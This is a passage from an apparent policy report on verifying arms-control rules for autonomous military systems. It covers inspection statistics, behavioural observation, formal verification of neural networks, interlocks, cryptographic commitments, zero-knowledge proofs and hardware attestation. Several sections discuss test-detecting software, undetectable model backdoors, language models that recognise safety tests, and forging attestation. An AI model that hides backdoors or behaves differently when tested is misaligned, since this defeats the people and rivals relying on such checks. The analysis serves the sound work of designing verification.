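The version for warheads appeared in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which Glaser, Barak and Goldston published in *Nature* in 2014. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to detectors on the far side. Dense parts block more of the beam, so the counts would normally form a secret picture of the design. To prevent this, the owner loads each detector beforehand with the count that a genuine warhead would block. These numbers are invented:

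| Detector | Loaded in advance | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a genuine warhead, they are all about 1,000, the same as the detectors would show with no object there.

The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead known to be genuine, and randomly chooses which set of loaded detectors to use on each object. With one reference and one fake, the owner has an even chance of escaping detection in each round. The chance of escaping all five is one in 32, consistent with the 95% confidence Glaser (2015) gave for five rounds. The procedure protects the owner's secrets only if the owner follows it, so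 a failed test can also expose part of the design.

Two years later, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) reported the first experiment in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They arranged aluminium and steel cubes under a hood to stand in for a warhead. Behind the cubes they put seven tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when struck by neutrons. The tubes have no electronics for either side to tamper with. The team loaded them so that a matching object would bring each tube's total to about 1,200 bubbles over ten runs.

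The matching object produced only the expected random variation. The team then tried four fakes. Reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube and removing one all produced unmistakable differences. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, because a genuine object would produce a mismatch at least that large about 1.3% of the time. That fake would fail the test only if the two sides had agreed to accept a false-alarm rate at least that high.

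Philippe and colleagues also calculated how well a cheat could do against a larger set of objects. If an owner presents *n* objects, of which all but the reference are fakes, and a mismatched object passes with probability β, the chance of escaping one round is at most

1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten objects and β at 10%, this is 19%. More rounds would reduce it.

The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it demonstrated the principle but not a working inspection system. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) tested a different method, which can also tell isotopes of the same element apart. Both methods can prove only that one object matches another. If the reference warhead is a fake, matching fakes will pass, so inspectors would need a reference they trust, perhaps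 one they choose from a missile on active duty. No treaty has used a zero-knowledge check on warheads.

### How many inspections are enough?

Even a good instrument can miss a violation, so governments have to decide how much of that risk to accept. In the early 1960s, seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so verifying a ban on all nuclear tests would require inspectors to visit some of the suspicious sites. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

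A hypothetical example shows why science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose 70 suspicious tremors occur each year, inspectors choose which sites to visit at random, and visiting the site of a secret test always reveals it. If Moscow held one secret test, three inspections would have a 4% chance of catching it and seven would have a 10% chance. If it held five, the chance of catching at least one would rise to 20% with three inspections and 42% with seven. An official who thinks a 20% risk of exposure would deter Moscow can accept three inspections, while one who fears even a single undetected test will reject seven.

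The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley draws on, describes how both sides of the test ban debate used such uncertainty. A state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed this would be easy and treated any chance of it as reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and conceal the work. Both sides made technical claims, but the science alone did not justify either side's standard of proof.

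Daley expects the argument over AI to become a loop. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see. The missing information leaves doubt about its compliance, and opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse because it also extracts more secrets from the same records.

Cold War history suggests that the loop can be broken. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year, and by 1988 American inspectors were living outside one of its missile factories. Better instruments helped, but Soviet policy had also changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. Daley suggests that experts from both sides test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for the later ban on all nuclear tests, but their work took two decades.

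### Agreements that nobody checks

States often make agreements without verification. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight: independent verification, unchecked self-reporting, consultation, and none. Nearly 40% had no oversight, the largest share of the four. INCSEA has annual reviews but no inspectors, so it would presumably count as consultation.

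The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its categories are rough. One heading applies the 40% figure to "regulated weapons", although the study counted agreements. The article also lists the SALT agreements of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, but the parties to SALT relied on their own intelligence, as Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An agreement without formal oversight may still be easy to monitor from outside.

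Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START. Its inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. The United States and Russia, the two countries with the most experience of checking each other's weapons, had therefore gone almost six years without inspections before the treaty ended.

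### From warheads to software

The procedures for these inspections would transfer to software more easily than the instruments would. An inspector could choose at random which patrol vessels to examine, and the owner could take apart the inspector's equipment beforehand. The two sides could also agree to erase everything except the verdict, as the Americans had to do with an X-ray that showed too much.

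The measurements are harder to replace. Fujimoto and Benz argue that treaty checks have relied on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, and that there is no equivalent way to reveal an AI system's harmful behavior in advance. A warhead's neutrons come from the material inside it, so its owner cannot change them by editing software.

Comparing two programs is easier than comparing two warheads. Two files either match exactly or they do not, so an inspector would need no 50% tolerance and no repeated counts. But the inspector would learn less from a match. An object identical to a genuine warhead is a warhead, which is all the inspector wants to know, but a program that matches the reference program may still take the patrol vessel within 300 metres of a warship if the reference program would.

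A navy can also show an inspector the approved program on one computer while another computer steers the vessel, whereas the Soviets could not fit an SS-20 and an SS-25 into the same canister. Swapping the warheads on a missile takes a crew, heavy equipment and time. INF inspectors could reach a base within nine hours of naming it, but a navy could finish a software update before they arrived.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could allow intrusive inspections, restrict computing hardware, or limit physical features and behavior that outsiders can observe. A navy might, for example, fit the patrol vessel's gun with a mechanical lock that only a person on board can remove. An inspector could check the lock without seeing any code. But the lock would also prevent the gun from returning fire, so the navy would have proved a stricter rule than the one it declared.

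## What can a rival learn by watching the systems from outside?

Ships that meet a navy's autonomous vessels can observe them even if the navy lets nobody read their software. In 2021 CNAS cited this as an advantage of rules about conduct. Whether other states can tell that a vessel is complying depends on how the rules are worded.

Three years later, Thomas Shugart listed in a CNAS report what a rival could probably verify about an uncrewed system and what it could not readily verify.

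| What the rival wants to know | Can it check? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Where the system is and how it is moving | Yes | Radar, cameras and other sensors |
| Whether it follows agreed rules in routine meetings | Yes | Watching the meetings |
| Its markings and lights | Yes | Looking at it |
| Whether its voice and position broadcasts are true | Yes | Comparing them with other sensor data |
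| Whether it is armed, and with what | For some systems | Looking at it |
| Whether a person or software controls it | Not readily | The difference is mostly in software |
| What it would do if attacked or closely approached | Not readily | The answer lies in its program or its operators' training |
| How its owner would react to losing it | Not readily | This depends on intentions, which can change |
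| Whether a navy or a contractor operates it | Not readily | Saildrone boats have worked in the Persian Gulf under contract to the US Navy |
| Which state owns it | Not readily | Several countries may have bought the same model |
| How many are in an area | Not readily | Many are small and hard to detect |
| Whether it carries nuclear weapons | Not readily | US policy is not to discuss which ships carry them |

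Under this division, a rival can check the patrol vessel's distance rule but not its firing rule. CNAS in effect treats the number of boats as partly checkable, since a rival can count the boats it sees but not the ones it misses. The distance rule has the same problem, because if a low, dark boat passes a warship at 300 metres and nobody notices, the rival's records will not contain the violation.

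### Three hundred clean meetings

Suppose the patrol vessel and others of its type break the 500-metre limit in a fraction *p* of their meetings with the rival's warships. If the meetings are independent, the chance of *n* meetings in a row without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 4.9%. A rival that has recorded 300 meetings without a violation can therefore be about 95% confident that the true violation rate is no higher than 1%.

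In general, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The last column below assumes 200 close meetings a year, the invented figure used earlier.

| Clean meetings | Highest violation rate still plausible | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
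| 40 | 7.2% | 10 weeks |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 years |

A violation rate of 1% would still mean two violations a year. The rival would need 15 years of meetings without a violation to rule out a rate above one in 1,000, and the owner would have changed the software many times by then. If the owner installed a new version every three months, the rival would get about 50 meetings with each, and even 50 meetings without a violation could not rule out a rate of nearly 6%.

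The calculation also assumes that the rival's crews notice every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that reports no harm from a treatment to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the crews notice only half of all violations, 300 clean meetings would be consistent with a violation rate as high as 2%.

Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. That would have taken existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of years, so they concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

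A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, considers this approach unrealistic because it ignores everything except the miles driven. Nobody builds an autonomous car without taking precautions, so the contributor prefers to ask how much a clean record adds to the confidence people already had. A rival navy could reason the same way. Suppose it thinks the patrol vessel is equally likely to always obey the distance rule or to break it in 5% of meetings. After 40 clean meetings, the navy should put the chance of perfect obedience at about 89%. Observation can therefore be quite persuasive if the rival starts with some trust and considers only a few possibilities.

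### Rules that peacetime never tests

This evidence doesn't help a rival check the rule on returning fire, because quiet meetings never test it. For encounters in which somebody fires at the vessel, or it mistakes a flare for gunfire, *n* is zero, so the highest plausible violation rate is 100%. A rival that initially put the chance of the vessel responding as declared at 50% would still put it at 50% after ten years of quiet meetings. Those meetings also wouldn't test a cap on return fire or a rule for breaking off a fight.

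A rival learns only a little from watching exercises. If it sees the vessel fire at targets, it learns how well the gun works, but the owner chose the targets and probably ordered the shots.

Even for a rule that the vessel follows every day, the record covers only the conditions in which the meetings took place. If 12 of the 300 clean meetings happened in fog, the violation rate in fog could plausibly be as high as 22%. CNAS warned that systems based on machine learning can perform well in one setting and fail badly when the environment changes. A crisis would change many conditions at once, with more ships, some of them behaving aggressively, and possibly radar jamming.

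The owner can also change the vessel's behavior deliberately. *JP 3-13.1*, the US doctrine on electronic warfare, lists the term "wartime reserve modes" for settings that militaries hold back for war. A patrol vessel could have a wartime mode for its conduct too, with different distances and a looser firing rule. This would not necessarily be deceptive, since few navies would expect an enemy to keep 500 metres away during a war. But the rival could not learn from peacetime observation what the wartime mode was or when the owner would switch to it. If the declared rules apply only in peacetime, the declaration should include that condition.

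### Is anybody steering?

A rival might care whether software or a remote operator controls a vessel, because an operator can reconsider and take a call from headquarters. The rival could try to tell which is in control by watching how the vessel moves.

Maresca, Grazioli and colleagues (2024), in *Are you a robot?*, tested whether an observer could tell if a program or a person was driving a simulated car. They recorded 260 pairs of one-minute drives in identical conditions, with an autonomous driving program controlling the car in one drive of each pair and a person using a steering wheel in the other. A second car followed and filmed. The researchers then trained classifiers, programs that sort examples into groups, on clips of 5 to 25 seconds. Using only the car's position in the video, the classifiers were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to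 about 93% when they also had data such as the car's speed, acceleration and distance from the centre of its lane.

This is decent evidence that software and people can have different driving styles, but the experiment used only one driving program. Its maker was not trying to imitate a person, whereas a navy could do so by adding small hesitations and errors to its vessels' steering. The result also may not carry over to vessels, because there are no lanes at sea.

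Even 93% accuracy would produce many false positives if autonomous vessels were uncommon. Suppose one vessel in ten is autonomous and the classifier is right 93% of the time about both kinds. In 1,000 sightings, it would correctly flag 93 autonomous vessels and wrongly flag 63 that people were steering, so about 40% of its flags would be wrong.

The answer would also have limited use. One operator may leave the steering to an autopilot and keep control of the gun, while another may steer by hand with the gun set to return fire automatically. A rival could not identify either arrangement from the vessel's course.

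Reaction time could be better evidence. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests that sensors could detect responses too fast for a person. If the operator works through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, the video takes about a quarter of a second to arrive and the command takes as long to return. A vessel that turned its gun toward a sudden noise after a tenth of a second must have acted by itself. But a slow response is no evidence of a human operator. The patrol vessel in the earlier example is programmed to wait for a second shot, which might come four seconds after the first.

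Kallenborn also considers a large number of drones a clue to autonomy, because people are unlikely to be able to steer hundreds of them individually. But the drones might only be following preprogrammed routes, and arms-control advocates have shown little concern about that kind of autonomy. Seeing the whole group adapt to something unexpected would be stronger evidence.

### Jamming the link to see what happens

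The rival could also jam the vessel's control link. If the jamming blocked every link and the vessel still avoided traffic and followed a warship, software would have to be steering it, though an operator might have been in control until the jamming began. If the vessel stopped or left, the rival would learn little, because the vessel's lost-link rule requires it to leave even if it is autonomous.

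CNAS uses the term "stimulative intelligence" for what a rival learns by provoking a system and watching how it reacts. An autonomous system's reaction reveals its programming, while a remotely piloted system's reaction reveals its operators' training and doctrine. A navy trying to verify a rival's declaration would therefore behave the same way as one looking for weaknesses.

Jamming is an especially provocative way to do this. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) classes it as electronic attack, the "offensive arm" of electronic warfare. CNAS expects both the United States and China to begin disrupting each other's communications if war breaks out, so an owner whose vessel suddenly goes silent beside a Chinese or American warship has reason to fear that war has started. CNAS therefore recommends that the two countries agree not to blind the sensors or disrupt the control links of each other's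 uncrewed systems. Such an agreement would make encounters safer but would rule out jamming as a method of verification.

The firing rule is even harder to check, because the only direct test is to shoot at the vessel. The rival would have to do this 300 times to get the same confidence as for the distance rule. If each test had a 1% chance of starting a real fight, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of starting at least one.

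### Evidence from the wreckage

After an incident, investigators may have more to examine. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. Kallenborn proposes that arms control include preparations to settle such disputes by examining how weapons behaved in combat and what remains of them, because anyone with basic programming skills can build a simple autonomous weapon and inspectors cannot watch every workshop.

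Investigators can sometimes recover flight logs, altitude data, images and video from a downed drone. They can also trace its components, as the research organisation Conflict Armament Research does. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (Mantas and Patsakis, 2021) describes the parts that make autonomous flight possible. An autopilot combines motion sensors with software, a GPS receiver lets the drone follow a route or return home, and some drones carry a small extra computer for demanding tasks such as avoiding obstacles.

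Kallenborn considers two findings especially informative. A drone that cannot receive remote commands probably operated autonomously, and one without a chip designed for AI probably lacked autonomous capabilities. The missing receiver is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, although it may only have flown to fixed coordinates. The missing chip is weaker evidence than Kallenborn suggests. Hobbyists have built paintball turrets that fire by themselves, and an ordinary processor could run the patrol vessel's three rules.

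If the wreck has both a receiver and an AI chip, as many modern drones would, the hardware alone can't show whether the drone was operating autonomously, because autonomy may be only a setting. Investigators would then need the logs, and a military drone may encrypt its logs or destroy itself. Kallenborn points out that investigators of commercial drones often have reference copies of the software to compare with what they find, but that no such copies are available for military models. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics*, from a NATO-linked centre for air power, adds that custom-built and heavily modified drones are harder to analyse. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023) calls the field relatively unexplored.

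At sea, the wreck may be on the seabed, where it is hard to examine. If the patrol vessel fires and survives, its owner has all the evidence and may be the only one who can read it. The rival would have little reason to believe the owner's copy of the log unless the vessel kept records that nobody could alter without being detected, which is a form of software check.

Forensic work also takes time. Kallenborn mainly wants to help governments punish and deter illegal use of autonomous weapons, and sanctions can wait for laboratory results. A government deciding whether to retaliate for the death of a crew may have only hours. The evidence would be more useful for ending a dispute than for preventing retaliation, though a cautious government might cite a promise to share it quickly as a reason to wait.

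### Writing rules that a rival can check

Lamberth and Scharre propose rules for how autonomous vessels behave near other ships, and for how armed ones signal that they are about to escalate. Such rules govern only conduct, so each navy can program its vessels as it likes. INCSEA worked on the same principle. For a rival to check a rule this way, the rule has to name a situation the rival can recognise and an action the rival can see. It should also apply often in peacetime so that a record can build up.

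The distance rule nearly qualifies. It should specify that the vessel will not close to within 500 metres by its own movement, since otherwise a warship could cause a violation by steering at it. The other two rules depend on things the rival cannot see, but they could be rewritten as follows (the figures are invented).

| Declared rule | Rewritten rule | What a violation looks like |
|---|---|---|
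| It fires only if fired upon. | Within two kilometres of a crewed warship, the gun stays at its highest angle. Before lowering it, the vessel sounds a siren and broadcasts a warning for 20 seconds. | The gun comes down without a full warning. |
| If it loses its control link for ten minutes, it leaves the area. | Whenever the vessel broadcasts a "link lost" signal, it moves away from any crewed warship and leaves the area within six hours. | The vessel approaches a warship or stays in the area after sending the signal. |

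Every close meeting tests the gun rule. After 300 meetings without a violation, the rival could be 95% confident that the gun comes down without warning in no more than about 1% of ordinary encounters. This would not prove what the vessel would do under fire, and a wartime mode could drop the rule altogether. But if a vessel that obeyed the rule mistook a flare for gunfire, the warship's crew would have 20 seconds to move away or call the owner. The same delay would let an attacker shoot for 20 seconds without a reply. A navy might accept that risk for a cheap boat with nobody aboard, but probably not for an expensive one.

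Under the rewritten lost-link rule, a rival can check that the vessel leaves after sending the signal, but not that it sends the signal every time the link fails. The owner may also be reluctant to announce that nobody can control its vessel, because a rival might seize it.

A rival cannot observe a cap on return fire in peacetime, however the rule is worded, because nobody can count a vessel's shots until it is in a fight. To convince the rival of the cap beforehand, the owner would have to offer evidence about the software.

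## Can software be checked without handing it over?

To prove from its software that the patrol vessel never fires first, or never returns more than a set amount of fire, the owner would have to convince its rival of four things: that nobody can rewrite the declared rule after an incident, that the software obeys the rule, that this software is installed on the vessel, and that it stays installed. Methods exist for proving each of these, and most let the owner keep its code private. But each method leaves something unproven, which the rival has to check another way or accept on trust.

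### Sealing the rule in advance

Fixing the rule is the easiest step. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the file, or find two files with the same code. In *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) put the whole Book of Genesis through a common hash function and got a 64-character code.

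The patrol vessel's owner could give its rival a hash of its rules today and the rules themselves after an incident. The rival would then hash the rules and check whether the two hashes match. The first hash is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the content without revealing it. Short rules need extra protection, because a rival could hash every limit from "1 metre" to "2,000 metres" and see which hash matched. The owner prevents this by adding a long random number to the rules before hashing them.

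A single hash of all the rules would force the owner to reveal everything or nothing. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) solves this problem for a possible deal on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete list of sites at the outset, but the list would show it where to strike if the talks collapsed. In the paper's scheme, North Korea lays a grid of 151,200 points over its territory, records the site at each point or the absence of one, and hashes each entry. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which a diplomat could bring to the first meeting on a piece of paper. To reveal one site later, North Korea hands over that entry and 18 other hashes. The United States can recompute the final hash from these without learning anything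 about the other sites.

Because the grid has exactly one entry for each point, it also prevents a state from sealing both a true entry and a false one and later opening whichever suits it. A state could do that if its commitments were not tied to locations. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it can name the coordinates and ask North Korea to prove whether the declaration includes the site. A navy could similarly reserve one entry for each vessel, rule and month. After a shooting in June, it would open the June firing rule for the vessel involved and keep that vessel's distance margins and wartime settings sealed.

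This would prove that the owner wrote the rule down before the shooting, but not that the rule was true, because the owner could have written down a false one. In the North Korean scheme, inspectors visit each site as its entry is opened, but for a patrol vessel they would need evidence about the software.

### Why passing a test proves little

The owner could invite the rival's officers to a test range and let them approach the vessel a thousand times, but its software could be written to behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The cars had passed their tests for years before researchers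 measured their exhaust on ordinary roads.

An inspector with Volkswagen's code could in principle have found the routine that detected emissions tests, but a trained model has no such routine. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for analysing the inner workings of neural networks are not yet mature enough to produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

An inspector may also be unable to find behavior that has been deliberately hidden. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it, a secret way of changing its answers, that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. For some kinds of model, this is true even if the inspector has the entire network and its training data. The proof relies on standard assumptions in cryptography, and its strongest version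 covers only fairly simple networks. An inspector who searches a model and finds nothing therefore cannot, in general, guarantee that it has no backdoor, though the proof is not evidence that anyone has planted one in a weapon.

Tests of a language model can mislead even if its owner is honest. AI developers have reported that their models sometimes write, during a safety test, that they are probably being tested. Such a model may behave differently at sea than in a test, so a vessel steered by one could pass every trial and its rival would still have learned little about how it would act at sea.

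### Proving a rule for every input

A test checks one input at a time, while formal verification mathematically proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). This makes it useful against hidden behavior. A backdoor's trigger is also an input, so if the trigger lies in that range and makes the system violate the property, no correct proof can exist.

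The usual tools work through a network layer by layer, calculating the highest and lowest values each layer can produce. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first layer calculates their sum and their difference, and the output adds the two. Suppose the rule is that the output must never exceed 3. The sum and the difference can each be as high as 2, so a crude calculation gives a maximum output of 4 and cannot confirm that the network follows the rule.

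The rule is true, because the output is always twice the first input and never exceeds 2. A better tool tracks how the sum and the difference depend on the same inputs. The crude tool can instead split each input's range at zero and check the four combinations separately. The upper limit it calculates for the output is then 3, which proves the rule.

Large networks can need an enormous number of splits. For the most common type of network, the problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially longer in the worst case as the network grows. A tool that runs out of time returns "unknown".

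### A proved rule and a near-collision

The best-known test case in this field, ACAS Xu, resembles the patrol vessel's distance rule. It is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that directs the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. The original design needed a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too big for older aircraft computers, so researchers proposed replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totaling about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

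Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Researchers check, for example, that the network orders a turn whenever another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But ordering a turn does not guarantee the aircraft will miss each other. That also depends on how quickly they turn and on what the network orders over the following seconds.

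Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that an early prototype of ACAS Xu, not the version in service, would prevent collisions. They made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant compliance with the system's instructions and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid and listed every way the two aircraft could come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other. Then they worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether any of these near-collisions could have begun with the aircraft more than 18 kilometres apart, outside the system's range.

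Some could, and the search usually found one in under a minute. The near-collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, they found about one near-collision in every 21 million encounters. A rival that had recorded 300 encounters would have had almost no chance of seeing such a rare fault.

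Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe for aircraft flying at about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour. The proof took 32 minutes. At slightly lower speeds, they found another near-collision in the original system. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports proofs that account for the aircraft's motion in two simplified systems inspired by early ACAS designs.

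A navy might be able to prove that a small steering network obeys a distance rule, but only under certain conditions. The proof might show that the vessel stays at least 500 metres from any warship travelling below 20 knots, in waves under two metres, as long as its radar reports the correct position. The owner would have to declare those conditions too, and a rival would learn from them when the guarantee stops applying.

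### Larger networks, narrower questions

Verification tools can now handle much larger networks than those in ACAS Xu, if the property being checked is narrow enough. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between such tools, in which the largest network has 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Outside the contest, *Veriphi* (2026) describes a test of one tool on a model that plans cargo for Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. The tool proved the property for four of ten sampled problems, taking an average of 2.6 seconds per problem.

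| Network | Parameters | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, each network | 13,000 | Does it give the right kind of order for every input in a wide range? |
| Airbus cargo model | 106 million | Does one plan still satisfy its constraints if the problem's figures change by up to 5%? |
| VGG16, which labels photographs | 138 million | Does the label of one photograph stay the same if some pixels change slightly? |

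Large language models can have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG16, and the contest included nothing near that size.

For the patrol vessel's camera, specifying what to prove is a bigger obstacle than size. A tool can prove that the model will give a particular photograph of a frigate the same label if the pixels change slightly. The navy would want to prove that the model recognises every warship, from every angle, in fog, but nobody knows how to write that as a range of pixel values. These tools can only start from an image whose contents have already been identified.

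Most tools analyse a mathematical description of the network, but the vessel runs code that rounds its numbers. Tools that check the code itself can handle only networks of up to about 64 to 512 neurons (the small units that make up a network), according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

The tools can also be wrong. The 2026 contest gave ten points for a correct answer and took away 150 for an incorrect one. An AI coding assistant wrote most of the second-place tool over two months. Rival navies would probably each want to choose a tool and have a neutral inspector run both, since neither navy could run its own tool on the other's network without seeing that network.

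### A simple lock around a complicated model

If nobody can prove what a model will do, the owner can put an interlock between the model and the gun. An interlock is a simpler device that blocks an action unless a condition is met, even if the main computer sends the command. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a radiation therapy machine whose designers left out the separate hardware interlocks used in an earlier machine and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients. The earlier machine had some of the same software faults, but its interlocks had stopped them from hurting anybody.

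The patrol vessel's owner could fit a counter that cuts power to the gun after 50 rounds in any ten minutes. In the growing exchange described earlier, the vessel fires back 15 rounds, then 18, then about 22, so the counter would stop it during its third response. An inspector could check the counter completely because it has no camera, no trained model and few possible states. The rival would then have good evidence that return fire is capped, which it could not get by watching the vessel in peacetime.

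A distance interlock with its own radar could also stop the vessel from coming within 600 metres of any large object. It would not have to tell a warship from a freighter, so the vessel would sometimes stop for freighters, and the proof would still depend on the radar. A promise to fire only if fired upon is much harder to enforce this way, because the interlock would have to recognise gunfire, the same task that made the main software hard to trust.

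Mittelsteadt applies a similar idea to software. He divides a weapon into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret and which inspectors assume could contain AI. The parts that control the use of force go in a verification zone, and the inspector traces where their orders come from. If an order to fire can come from a quarantine zone, AI might be giving it. To control this, the owner can leave out any physical connection between the zones or send all orders through a checkpoint. The checkpoint is a short program that might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but block its order to fire.

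Mittelsteadt designed this method for rules that require a person to decide on the use of force. The patrol vessel may fire without a human decision, so the inspector would instead check that every order to fire passes through the declared rule and the round counter. Most of the vessel's code, including its navigation software, could stay secret.

He acknowledges that the parts of current weapons are often too interconnected to separate like this, so navies might have to wait for new designs. His scheme also keeps the operating system secret from inspectors. If that system runs the checkpoint, it could interfere with the checkpoint's decisions. The checkpoint would be more convincing if it ran on its own processor and the only wire to the gun passed through that processor.

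### Proving an answer without showing the model

A model's owner can prove to a rival's inspector what the model calculated without handing it over. The method is a zero-knowledge proof, a technique that physicists have also adapted for warheads. The owner commits to the model and a camera image, then proves that the model produced the answer "warship" from that image, without revealing the model or the image.

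These proofs used to be impractically slow. In *zkCNN* (2021), Liu, Xie and Zhang needed 88 seconds to prove a single answer from an image network with 15 million parameters, although checking the proof took less than a tenth of a second. In 2025, Xie, Lu and colleagues reported in *zkPyTorch* a proving time of 2.2 seconds for the same type of network. A language model with 8 billion parameters took them 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word).

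If the patrol vessel's camera model processed ten images a second, proving one hour of its outputs would take about 22 hours at the 2025 speed. Proving only the outputs from the last ten seconds before a shot would take less than four minutes. The technique therefore suits investigations much better than constant monitoring.

Each proof covers only the inputs that the owner supplies. If somebody fed the model a fake image, the proof would still be valid. It also does not show how the model would treat the next image. In principle, an owner could use the technique to prove that its hidden model had passed formal verification, but this would add another heavy computation to one that is already slow. Researchers developed these proofs mainly for civilian services, such as showing that a company ran the model its customer paid for. There is no public record of a trial on a weapon.

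### Is this the software aboard?

An owner that honestly tells a rival what software its machines are running can still be wrong. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital prepared new software for its eight servers, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. When the market opened on 1 August, the old code on that server began sending orders without stopping. Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it, by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

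Attestation, a signed report from hardware stating which software it is running, would help with this. On the patrol vessel, it could work as follows:

1. As the vessel's computer starts, a security chip hashes each program before it runs.
2. The rival sends the chip a new random number, so that the owner cannot replay an old report.
3. The chip signs the number and the hashes with a secret key stored inside it.
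4. The rival checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software that the inspector approved.

The owner could use the same reports to find the one vessel in its fleet with last year's firing rule.

The reports are weaker evidence for the rival. They show that a chip with the right key measured the approved software, but that chip might not be connected to the computer that controls the gun. Attestation usually protects a machine's user from thieves and hackers, but here the suspected cheat owns the machine and can use a navy's laboratories, for as long as it needs, to try to extract the secret key. If it succeeds, it can forge any report.

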